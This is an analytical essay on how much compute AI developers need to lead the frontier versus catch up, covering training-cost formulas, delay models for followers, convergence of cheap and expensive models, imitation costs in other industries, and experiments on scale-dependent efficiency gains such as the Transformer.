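# The compute needed to lead in AI and the compute needed to catch up

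## What leaders and followers use compute for

Compute is the computing work used to build or run an AI system. Researchers measure it in arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) or in money. Building a leading general-purpose system from scratch takes a great deal of compute, as well as data and specialised staff. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) puts the total cost at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Yet developers with far smaller budgets keep releasing models that can do what the leading models did some months earlier. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates that the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was about three months behind the best public models on 3 December 2026.

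These observations lead to the claim that compute limits who can reach a new capability first, but not who can match the leader about a year later. A leader here is a developer that reaches a capability first, and a follower is one that reaches it after someone has shown it to be possible. The claim implies that a developer with too little compute cannot lead, but not that the developer with the most compute always will.

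The claim about leading and the claim about catching up can each be true without the other. If every new capability takes an enormous training run, and knowing how the leader did it doesn't reduce the compute needed, then compute limits leaders and followers alike, and only the claim about leading is true. If progress instead comes from ideas that leak out quickly and that any competent laboratory can test with little compute, a small developer could lead as well as follow, and only the claim about catching up is true. Both claims are false if a small developer leads with a secret method and rivals who don't know it need far more compute to reach the same level.

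So an argument about leading may not apply to catching up, and vice versa. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, mainly concludes that compute is the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and that greater efficiency probably cannot make up for having ten times less. This supports the claim about leading. Catching up is different, because a company can reach today's frontier next year without overcoming a ten-fold disadvantage. The essay also describes a roughly constant lag between open models and the frontier, which fits both claims. But one explanation it offers is that the followers' compute may have grown about as fast as the leaders'. If so, we cannot tell from the steady lag what would happen to followers whose compute stopped growing.

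### What a developer buys

The final training run produces the released model and has two stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, which according to Bengio and colleagues takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the model, partly by showing it good examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the better attempts.

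AI companies use much of their research compute before the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list the other uses as experiments at various scales, generating data, testing which ideas work, and training models that are never released. Experiments take a lot of compute because a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so researchers have to try it at several sizes. Generating data means running existing models to write material for training the next model, such as worked solutions to problems. Research compute includes all these uses and the final runs. Final runs took less than a quarter of it at the three companies for which Denain and Wu could make estimates.

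Counting in operations and counting in money can give quite different pictures. Denain and Wu convert one into the other like this:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10^25 operations on Nvidia's H800 chips, which peak at 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, needs about 11 million chip-hours if it achieves 25% of that peak. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $22 million. Denain and Wu allow for 15% to 35% of peak in pre-training and for prices from $1.50 to $3, which puts the cost between about $12 million and $56 million. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, because of waiting, failed jobs and debugging, so a dollar spent on research usually buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final training.

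Denain and Wu reason that if most of a leader's spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer from the leader could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The competitor might learn from publications or rumours, from studying how the leader's model behaves, or just from knowing that the result is possible. It might also use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Distillation needs an existing teacher, so, as Bengio and colleagues point out, it cannot directly push the frontier forward, though it can spread advanced capabilities faster.

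The follower still has to do its own training run. Epoch AI assumes that this takes three months, during which the leader moves further ahead. Leading companies can copy too, since they read the academic literature and can study open models. A trick that helps both sides equally leaves a ten-fold gap in compute unchanged.

Developers also need compute for inference, which is running the finished model for users. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher and co-founder of Epoch AI, told Scientific American (*What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*) that if ten times as many people use AI ten times as heavily, providers need close to a hundred times the compute. Developers have to divide their chips between serving users and doing research. OpenAI used about half its compute for each in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch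 AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and training that year and $2.7 billion on inference.

### Training efficiency and binding constraints

Training efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. Better algorithms and better data raise it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by training efficiency, where efficiency equals 1 at a fixed starting point. A developer can double its effective compute by training on twice as many chips or by finding a method twice as efficient.

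Suppose a capability takes 100 units of effective compute. The leader can put 100 units of actual compute into a training run, and the follower can put in 40. A year later they have the same compute budgets as before, but both know methods that are five times as efficient.

| | Training efficiency | Leader's effective compute | Follower's effective compute | Actual compute needed for the capability |
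|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| A year later | 5 | 500 | 200 | 20 |

The fall from 100 to 20 in the last column is an example of what *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) calls the access effect, in which a given level of performance takes less compute over time. The paper also describes a performance effect, in which a fixed amount of compute achieves higher performance over time. In this example, the leader's effective compute rises from 100 to 500 and the follower's from 40 to 200. Both effects come from the same improvement, so a follower can reach the old capability and still be no nearer to the leader. The catch-up rate is the factor by which the least compute needed for a known capability falls in a year, which is five in this example.

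A constraint is binding if more of the scarce input, with all else unchanged, would change the outcome. A company's compute can therefore be a binding constraint on leading but not on catching up. At the start, compute is binding for the follower, since 60 more units would have given it the capability. A year later, it has 40 units and needs only 20 to match that capability, so ten more would make no difference. But it would need 100 units to match the leader's new model, so compute is still binding for that goal.

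The example leaves out research. Suppose the follower's 40 units have to cover research as well as the final run. The 20-unit run leaves 20 for working out the better method. That may be ample if the leader has published the method and a few checks suffice. If the follower has to repeat 200 units' worth of the leader's experiments, it won't have enough compute, however little the final run needs. Much of the disagreement about catching up is about how much of this research a follower can skip.

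It also assumes that the better method helps both companies equally. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, and Epoch AI cites the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, as an example. If the new method multiplied the leader's efficiency by five and the follower's only by three, the follower would have 120 units of effective compute. That is slightly more than the old capability requires, but the follower would be further behind the leader than before. The catch-up rate can therefore differ from the frontier efficiency gain, which is the yearly improvement in what the best methods achieve at the largest scale.

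### What it means to match a leader

An equal score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is the easiest kind of match to check but also the easiest to misjudge, because the result depends on the tasks. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, revised its composite index in October 2026 so that tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of it. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one. That model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had the highest score of any model, 67%, on one test of work in a computer terminal. On a test of scientific research in the same kind of terminal, it scored 34%, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Developers cannot train on questions they have never seen, even by accident, which probably explains part of the wider gap. But the revision also added tests on different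 subjects, so privacy may not explain all of it. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, also found open models about twice as far behind on private tests as on public ones.

A stricter sense of catching up is equal usefulness across the tasks people actually want done, counting price and speed as well as quality. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives results for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, on private tasks that call for spreadsheets, presentations and design mock-ups. It came second of all models, with a rating of 1543 against 1574 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its analysis was as good as Fable 5's, but its presentation was weaker. It also took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than the lower-scoring Claude Opus 4.8, so a customer in a hurry might reasonably have chosen Opus 4.8.

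Price can favour followers too. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, describes large savings once an open model can do a given task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible and many people, including Lambert, keep paying for those models. A follower may then be better value than the leader for tasks that the leader could already do last year, but still be unable to replace it for tasks that became possible this year.

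Matching can also mean being able to serve the model to everyone who wants to use it. Moonshot struggled to do this at first with Kimi K3. Within days of the model's release in July 2026, it stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had nearly reached its capacity, according to ABC News' *China's new AI model halts new subscriptions as demand swamps capacity* (2026). Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said that Moonshot lacked the chips for the surge, but thought the more likely root cause was that the company had not foreseen how popular the model would be. Leaders also run short of capacity. Scientific American reported that in spring 2026 Anthropic made its subscribers' usage limits run down faster at busy hours. A follower that publishes its model's parameters can leave much of the serving to others, if they have the chips.

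Training a model and serving it to users draw on different parts of the compute budget. A follower may be able to match a leader's scores with a cheaper training run, but it would still need enough chips to serve millions of users. The claim about catching up could therefore be true for scores but not for service.

### Leaders and followers in December 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, though their order depends on the test. The November ranking in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology.

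The followers are Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax in China, Mistral in France and Amazon in the United States. These labels describe overall position, so a follower can still lead on one capability, as Moonshot did on the terminal test. The leaders have also followed one another. OpenAI released the first reasoning model, o1, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and several other developers had their own within months.

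Some followers have very little compute compared with the leaders. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. Among the largest users, though, the companies with the most compute do not always have the most capable models. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.00 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. The margins of error are wide, and Anthropic has arranged for more compute since then. Still, Anthropic had the top model in November 2026 after starting the year with roughly a third less compute than OpenAI, and Meta was not among the three leaders despite having the equivalent of a million H100s.

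Amazon is an unusual follower because it rents computing capacity to leading developers. Its Ergo model scored 323 on the scale that Raschka uses, below Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 368. Amazon may not have given its own model builders all the compute they could use, but the scores suggest that a company's access to chips is not enough to explain its place.

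## Models of falling training costs and the follower's delay

A developer that cannot afford to train a given AI model today may be able to afford an equally capable one later, because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. How long it has to wait depends on how much less compute it has than the leader, how quickly methods improve and how quickly its own compute grows. Economists and AI researchers have built simple theoretical models of this. In all of them, known capabilities spread to developers with smaller budgets, but the models differ on whether the developers with the largest budgets keep an advantage that matters.

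### Why leaders stay ahead as costs fall

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, divide training into two steps. Money spent on training, i, buys a number of operations, b, which depends on hardware prices. Those operations produce performance, p, which depends on the algorithms:

b = H(i) and p = F(b), so p = F(H(i))

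Both H and F improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Two trends account for most of that fall. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, a fourfold increase over the period. Better algorithms halved the compute needed for the same accuracy about every nine months, a reduction of about 40-fold. Together, these trends would cut the cost about 160-fold, not far from the actual fall of at least 200-fold.

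On a graph of performance against spending, these improvements move the whole curve to the left (the access effect) and up (the performance effect).

Pilz, Heim and Brown illustrate this with a company that spends heavily to push the frontier, a smaller company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with a given capability, X. As efficiency improves, the heavy spender reaches X, then the smaller company, then the individual. But each improvement also helps the heavy spender, so the order of the three doesn't change as X spreads. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add that by the time the smaller company reaches X, the heavy spender may already have a further capability, Y.

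The order matters less where performance has a ceiling. Classifiers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would add little. The application can also set a practical ceiling. If it only has to recognise a fixed set of spoken commands, its users gain nothing when the underlying model gets better at rare words. Near a ceiling the curve is almost flat. Moving it to the left still makes the task cheaper for followers, but the leader has little room to improve. Followers can then match the leader's current performance on that task, not only its past performance.

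Even then the leader may keep its customers. It may have built its model into products that people already use, or its size may lower its costs. In trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent, a tiny advantage may be enough to win.

The basic form of this model assumes that every developer spends the same amount each year, but leaders have spent more and more. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in cloud compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could reach the same performance for a tenth of the price. Despite such savings, OpenAI went on to train a more expensive model, GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million.

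Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a reason for this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He imagines that a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. A method that doubles efficiency would let a company reach 60% for $50 million. Amodei argues that the company will still spend $100 million or more, rather than save the difference, because a more capable model is worth so much. On these numbers, a $100 million model would then solve about 66% of the tasks.

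So a large fall in the cost of a known capability need not reduce the leader's demand for compute. The argument depends on stronger models continuing to earn enough to cover their costs. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that if revenue stopped keeping up with spending, the compute gap between leaders and followers could shrink. Amodei also had a stake in the conclusion, since his essay defends restrictions on chip sales to China, where some of Anthropic's competitors are. But the jump in spending from GPT-3 to GPT-4 fits the argument.

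### The length of the delay

A simple formula roughly estimates how long a follower takes to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader has R times as much training compute as the follower. Each year, better methods multiply both sides' training efficiency by a, and both sides multiply their compute by c. Followers may also save compute in ways that leaders don't, such as by training on the leader's outputs. Let m be the factor by which these savings multiply the follower's effective compute.

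If the leader's effective compute today is 1, the follower's is m/R. After t years, the follower's has grown to (m/R) × (ac)^t. It reaches the leader's original level when this equals 1, which happens after

t = ln(R/m) ÷ ln(ac) years

The table shows the delay for R = 10, a = 3 and c = 5, and for some variations on these values. Some real gaps are larger than ten-fold, such as Anthropic's lead over MiniMax and Z.ai. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses similar growth rates, with algorithms improving 2.8-fold a year and training compute growing five-fold, though other estimates of a differ a good deal.

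| Case | R | a | Follower's c | m | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides' compute grows | 10 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| The follower also has a four-fold saving of its own | 10 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The gap is a hundred-fold | 100 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 20 |
| The follower's compute only doubles each year | 10 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| The follower's spending is flat, but chips get cheaper | 10 | 3 | 1.4 | 1 | 19 |
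| The follower's compute is flat | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 25 |
| The follower's compute is flat, but it has a four-fold saving | 10 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

In the case with a ten-month delay, the follower's compute grows 3.9-fold before it catches up, while better methods make training 2.5 times as efficient. The follower therefore uses about 39% as much compute as the leader did. The follower's compute growth closes most of the gap. If its compute stops growing, better methods have to close the whole ten-fold gap, which takes 25 months.

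The delay grows with the logarithm of the gap, so a hundred-fold gap takes only twice as long to close as a ten-fold one. Doubling R adds about three months if the follower's compute is growing five-fold a year, and about eight months if it is flat.

Under the formula with m = 1, a follower whose compute is growing needs at least one-fifteenth of the leader's compute to catch up within a year, and one whose compute is flat needs at least a third. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore catch up within a year while its chip supply was growing, but not after the supply had stopped growing. Compute can still limit a follower, though catching up takes much less of it than leading does.

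The 25 months apply to the capability that the leader had when the follower's compute stopped growing. If the leader's compute keeps growing five-fold a year, the leader will reach new capabilities faster than better methods can make them achievable with the follower's fixed compute. A capability that the leader reaches one year after the follower's compute stops growing would take the follower about 43 months to match.

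### How the assumptions change the delay

The calculation assumes that both sides have the same methods, but leaders now publish much less about theirs than they used to. Pilz, Heim and Brown describe how OpenAI gave details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. When leaders withhold their methods, outsiders have to wait for leaks, hire people who know the methods or find them independently. If the follower learned each method six months late, its delay would grow from about 10 months to between 12 and 13, because growth in compute would make up for some of the missing efficiency. With flat compute, the delay would grow by the full six months.

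A method that works best in very large training runs may also help the follower less than the leader. If methods only doubled the follower's efficiency each year, while its compute still grew fivefold, the delay would be exactly 12 months.

R should also compare only the compute used for the final training run, because that is all the formula covers. A follower that spends most of its compute on working out how to do that run has less left for the run itself. If the follower waits for the leader's release before it starts training, its delay also includes the length of its own run, perhaps three months.

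The ratio between the two budgets, R, may also change. If the leader's compute grows five-fold a year and the follower's only two-fold, R rises from 10 to 25 within a year. The follower would need about 15 months to match what the leader can do at the start, but about 22 months to match what it can do a year later. This is a realistic worry because the largest investors have increased their spending much faster than others, as Pilz, Heim and Brown also report.

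Measuring capability on a single scale is perhaps the greatest simplification. In January 2025, Amodei judged that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released the month before, was close in performance to American models seven to ten months older. But he called such comparisons a crude average and said that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still much better at real-world coding. A follower can be a few months behind on one task and much further behind on another, so no single estimate of the delay will be right for every user.

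A single scale also works badly when developers discover a new kind of training. In 2024, companies began using reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and they all spent little on it at first. According to Amodei, spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Any company with a strong pre-trained model could afford that, so the leaders' much larger budgets gave them little advantage at this stage. Amodei called this a temporary "crossover point" and expected it to end quickly as everyone spent more. Nearly two years later, the best open-weight model was only about three months behind by Raschka's estimate, so any separation has been much smaller than Amodei's prediction suggested.

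### Savings that help followers more than leaders

In an Epoch AI essay on whether developers with less compute can compete at the frontier, Anson Ho argues that a saving narrows the gap only if it helps those developers more than it helps the leaders. Such a saving raises m in the formula. Ho considers three ways a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might gain an advantage: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and using the leaders' models.

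Ho concludes that the invention of new methods probably favours the leaders, if it favours anyone. Leaders can test more ideas and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google also developed modern language models based on the Transformer, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, and reasoning models. However, having little compute could also encourage invention. Developers with little compute have to be economical, and they risk less when they try an unusual idea because a failed training run costs them less. DeepSeek, for example, has produced several well-known methods.

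The list of inventions shows that companies with a lot of compute made these discoveries but, as Ho concedes in a note, it doesn't show that the discoveries required that much. A small laboratory might have found some of them if it had employed the same people.

Copying saves a follower some of the cost of research, but Ho doubts that this could make up for a tenfold gap, partly because leaders copy too. Ho also cites research finding that a 10% increase in related companies' research spending raised a company's market value by 2% to 3%. Ho acknowledges that this is weak evidence about compute, since market value depends on many other things.

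Copying can help a follower catch up a lot sooner even if it never narrows the compute gap. The rate a is high for followers partly because they can use what others discover. If a follower had to rely more on its own discoveries and its efficiency grew only 1.5-fold a year instead of threefold, its delay would rise from 10 months to 14 with growing compute, and from 25 months to more than five and a half years with flat compute. Savings keep the delay short even when both sides share them. If only followers have them, they can shorten the delay further and narrow the gap at the frontier.

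Ho thinks training on the outputs of leaders' models helps followers most. It may reduce the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. If that is right, m is between 1 and 10. With our other values, even m = 2 would cut the delay from 10 months to 7. However, leaders can limit this benefit by keeping their strongest models internal or releasing them only to selected customers. Followers also have to do a lot of their own reinforcement learning to build strong reasoning models.

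### Whether cheap and expensive models converge

A follower who is years behind can still produce a model nearly as good as the leader's if recent progress has been small. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this will happen in AI. They call models trained on a small, fixed budget "meek" and predict that these will approach the performance of the best models, even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially.

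Their argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. They use a scaling law that gives the loss L from training compute C, counted in operations:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

More compute cannot reduce the loss below 1.7, because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times as much compute reduces the loss above that level, the avoidable loss, by about 30%. Each further tenfold increase removes about 30% of a smaller amount, so the improvements shrink.

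Gundlach and colleagues compare a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with a leader that starts at $1,000 and raises its spending 3.57-fold each year. Cheaper chips and better algorithms help both. They multiply the small developer's effective compute by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year and, together with its growing budget, the leader's by about 14. If both start with C₀ operations, the difference in loss after t years is

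ΔL = 1070 × [(3.92^t × C₀)^(−0.155) − (14^t × C₀)^(−0.155)]

Both terms shrink towards zero, and so does the difference between them, but the leader's term shrinks faster at first. The gap therefore grows before it closes. It is widest after

t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 × ln 3.57)

which is about 3.3 years. With $1,000 buying 10^20 operations at the start, as in the paper, the formula gives these values:

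| Year | Leader's budget | Loss of the $1,000 model | Loss of the leader's model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |

Between the peak and the tenth year, the leader goes from spending 70 times as much as the small developer to spending about 336,000 times as much, yet its advantage in loss falls by more than half. The timing of the peak is much less certain than the decline that follows it. With an older scaling law, in which loss falls more slowly with compute, the gap would not peak until about the tenth year. The leader's spending also can't keep growing at this rate, since it would pass $100 trillion before year 20. But Gundlach and colleagues find that slowing or stopping the growth after five years makes little difference to the gap.

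The small developer's delay gets longer throughout. The developer would reach the leader's year-10 loss only in year 19, and each additional year of the leader's growth would add about 11 months to the delay. The follower therefore falls further behind in time, even as the gap in loss between its models and the leader's narrows.

Gundlach and colleagues looked at the limited evidence from actual models. Scores on a test of general knowledge had converged quickly between the best models that cost $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (short pieces of text) to run and the best models at any price. But a model that is cheap to run may have been expensive to train. When they used parameter count as a rough substitute for training compute, the gap appeared to be constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

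It is also uncertain whether a small difference in loss matters. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and little of that text involves elementary arithmetic, so a model that learns the rules of arithmetic predicts those passages much better while its average loss barely changes. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that small differences may decide the outcome when AI systems compete. Their argument applies best to models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. They are unsure whether it applies to models that learn by reinforcement or from data generated by other models, two methods developers now rely on heavily, because such models can acquire skills that human text does not contain.

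Fogelson and colleagues, who include all three of the earlier paper's authors, have since narrowed the claim. They prove that the gap eventually disappears if a measure of performance never falls as compute increases and has an upper limit, as a test score capped at 100% does. For most measures without a limit, the gap does not disappear. It lasts if the measure grows at least as fast as log(log C), where C is effective compute, and fades away if the measure grows more slowly. This is the threshold because, leaving the starting budget aside, the first logarithm turns 14^t and 3.92^t into 2.64t and 1.37t, which always differ by a factor of 1.93, and the second turns that factor into a constant difference.

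The same models can converge on one measure and not on another. Suppose that a task consists of n steps and that a model fails each step with probability e, independently of the others. The longest task that it can complete with probability q has

n = ln q ÷ ln(1 − e) steps

A model that gets 99% of steps right can complete a task of about 69 steps half the time, while one that gets 99.9% right can manage about 693. A difference of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step therefore makes the task ten times as long. This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the task, whereas in real tasks models can notice and correct mistakes. But it shows why a small difference in accuracy may matter a great deal.

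The measure that matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues describe a software engineer who checks an AI agent's code after every few hours' worth of work and wants each piece to be correct. As accuracy approaches 100%, this engineer has less reason to pay for the leader's model. Another engineer wants to hand over the longest task an agent can do, and will continue to benefit from stronger agents. Chess programs are still improving, but any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so the strongest programs have no advantage for people who need only that level of play.

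Convergence is therefore a better guide to whether followers will reach a known capability than to who will lead. Followers can expect to manage a fixed task eventually, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, as long as they keep benefiting from better hardware and methods. But if a contract always goes to the best model, the leader wins it however narrow the gap. Even where the gap must eventually close, it may widen for years first, so the theorem does not show that followers will catch up within a year.

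### Imitation in other industries

Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published the first empirical study of the cost of copying products in 1981. They collected data on 48 new products from major companies in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries in the north-eastern United States. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitating a product cost about 65% as much on average as developing the original, and took about 70% as long. These costs covered everything from applied research to building a plant and starting to sell the product. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the researchers relied on the original companies' estimates.

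Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what the innovator had spent. For about one in seven, it cost at least as much as the original, often because the innovator's long experience with related products had given it practical knowledge that its patents did not reveal and competitors could not easily get. Patents themselves were a weaker obstacle. Companies estimated that a patent typically raised imitation costs by 11%, and competitors copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

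If a saving of this size applied to compute, m would be about 1.5, and the ten-month delay in our example would fall modestly, to about eight months. The comparison is loose, because Mansfield's costs include factories and marketing as well as research, and an imitator in the chemical industry could not train its product on the output of the original. The 70% also compares how long each company took to develop its product, whereas the delay in the formula is how long after the innovator the imitator finished.

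The imitators also had to do some research themselves. Mansfield describes research as partly a way for a company to understand others' discoveries and respond to them quickly, and reports that companies with relatively large research budgets tend to adopt outside technology sooner. An AI developer that cut its experiments to the minimum might save compute at first but become slower at recognising and using its competitors' ideas.

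Copying may also get more expensive as the follower gets closer to the leader. *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995 working paper, published in a journal in 1997) builds this into a model of economic growth in which some countries invent technologies and others copy them. Copying costs less than inventing over some range, so the followers grow faster and converge towards the leaders. But copying costs tend to rise, which slows the followers down. One reason to expect this is that followers copy the cheapest and best-known technologies first, leaving the harder ones. In the long run, discoveries in the leading economies determine the growth rate of all the countries.

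In AI, m therefore probably depends on how far behind the follower is. If m stayed at 20 while R was 10, the formula would give a delay of minus three months, and the follower would be ahead of the developer it was copying. That cannot last, because a follower that has caught up has no stronger model to learn from and no unfamiliar methods to copy. Its special savings would shrink as it approached the leader, until m was close to 1. So a follower with less compute could stay close behind by copying, but to get ahead it would have to discover something the leader had not.

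## Experiments comparing old and new training methods

How soon a follower catches up depends partly on how fast training efficiency improves. Most of the delays calculated above assume a threefold gain each year. Researchers can test such figures by training models with older and newer methods on controlled budgets and comparing the compute each needs to reach the same result. If the older method needs 60 units of compute and the newer one needs 10, the saving is sixfold.

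Released models differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to estimate the effect of the training method alone. In an experiment, researchers can hold the data fixed and change only the method. But few can afford to train large models, so they have to assume that what they find in small models also holds at the frontier.

### Many small savings and one large one

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models had become 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They took a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and replaced its newer components with older ones, one at a time. Most of the newer components only slightly reduced the compute needed for training. A better activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) reduced it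 by a factor of 1.17, a better way of encoding word order by 1.44, and newer learning-rate schedules by less than 1.05.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings from four components gave a factor of 3.55, but replacing all four at once saved only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. Multiplying savings from separate papers can therefore exaggerate progress considerably.

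A much larger saving came from the Transformer, which began replacing an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), in 2017. The team trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 11 million on the same collection of web text, and tuned the learning rate for each with equal effort. In the first version of the paper, the Transformer's saving was 6.3-fold at about 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. In a revised version, it rises from 7.9-fold to 29-fold.

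The Transformer is thus a scale-dependent improvement, one whose savings grow with training compute. The reason lies in the curves that relate loss L to compute C. With 1.9 as the loss that no amount of compute can remove, they have the form

LSTM: L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = B × C^(−β)

Because β is larger than α, the Transformer's loss falls faster as compute increases, and its saving grows in proportion to C^(β/α − 1), where C is the Transformer's compute. If α and β were equal, the saving would be the same at every scale. The measurements imply that the saving grows about 2.5-fold with each tenfold increase in C.

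Gundlach and colleagues identify one other improvement whose benefit depends strongly on scale, a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the compute saved by this change from known scaling laws rather than measuring it. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) points out that the saving is slight at around 10^20 FLOP and nearly tenfold at the largest scale Gundlach and colleagues consider.

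To compare their results with history, Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to much larger training runs. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as the frontier in 2023, the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 725, the Chinchilla correction by 3.7 and everything else by 2.6. The combined gain since 2012 is 6,930-fold, or 2.23-fold a year. At 2 × 10^23 FLOP, their frontier for 2025, the combined gain is 21,400-fold. The revised version of the paper lowers the gain up to 2023 to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year.

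### Who benefits from scale-dependent improvements

Suppose a leader has ten times as much compute as a follower and both switch from LSTMs to Transformers. The leader's efficiency gain is about 2.5 times the follower's, because the gain is larger for larger models. The gap between them therefore grows from tenfold to 25-fold, measured by the compute LSTMs would need to reach the same results. Gundlach and colleagues conclude from this that new designs may increase inequality between developers.

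How much a new method helps a follower catch up depends on when each side gets it. If a leader had trained a huge LSTM just before the Transformer appeared, a follower using the new design could have matched it with a tiny fraction of the compute, and the larger the LSTM, the more compute the follower would have saved. Once both sides use Transformers, matching the leader's model takes as much compute as the leader used, until someone finds a further improvement.

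The historical rate of efficiency gains can therefore overstate how fast the compute needed to reproduce an existing model falls. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a hypothetical example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and invent nothing for the next seven years, but keep training larger models. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times greater at the scale of 2025 than at that of 2018, the usual method of measurement would show a further tenfold gain in efficiency, or about 40% a year, even though reproducing a 2018 Transformer would take as much compute as before.

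Much of the 2.1-fold or 2.23-fold yearly gain is of this kind, since it is what developers gained over the LSTM while their compute was growing. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates that the gain for a model trained with a fixed 10^18 FLOP was 155-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 1.58-fold a year. Even this smaller gain includes the one-time switch to Transformers.

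Scale-dependent improvements may also be harder for small developers to discover. At 10^15 FLOP, the Transformer's advantage was modest enough that tuning the LSTM well might have hidden much of it. A developer running larger experiments would have seen a much bigger difference. A follower can skip these experiments if the leader publishes the method, so scale dependence makes compute more important for discovering a method than for copying it.

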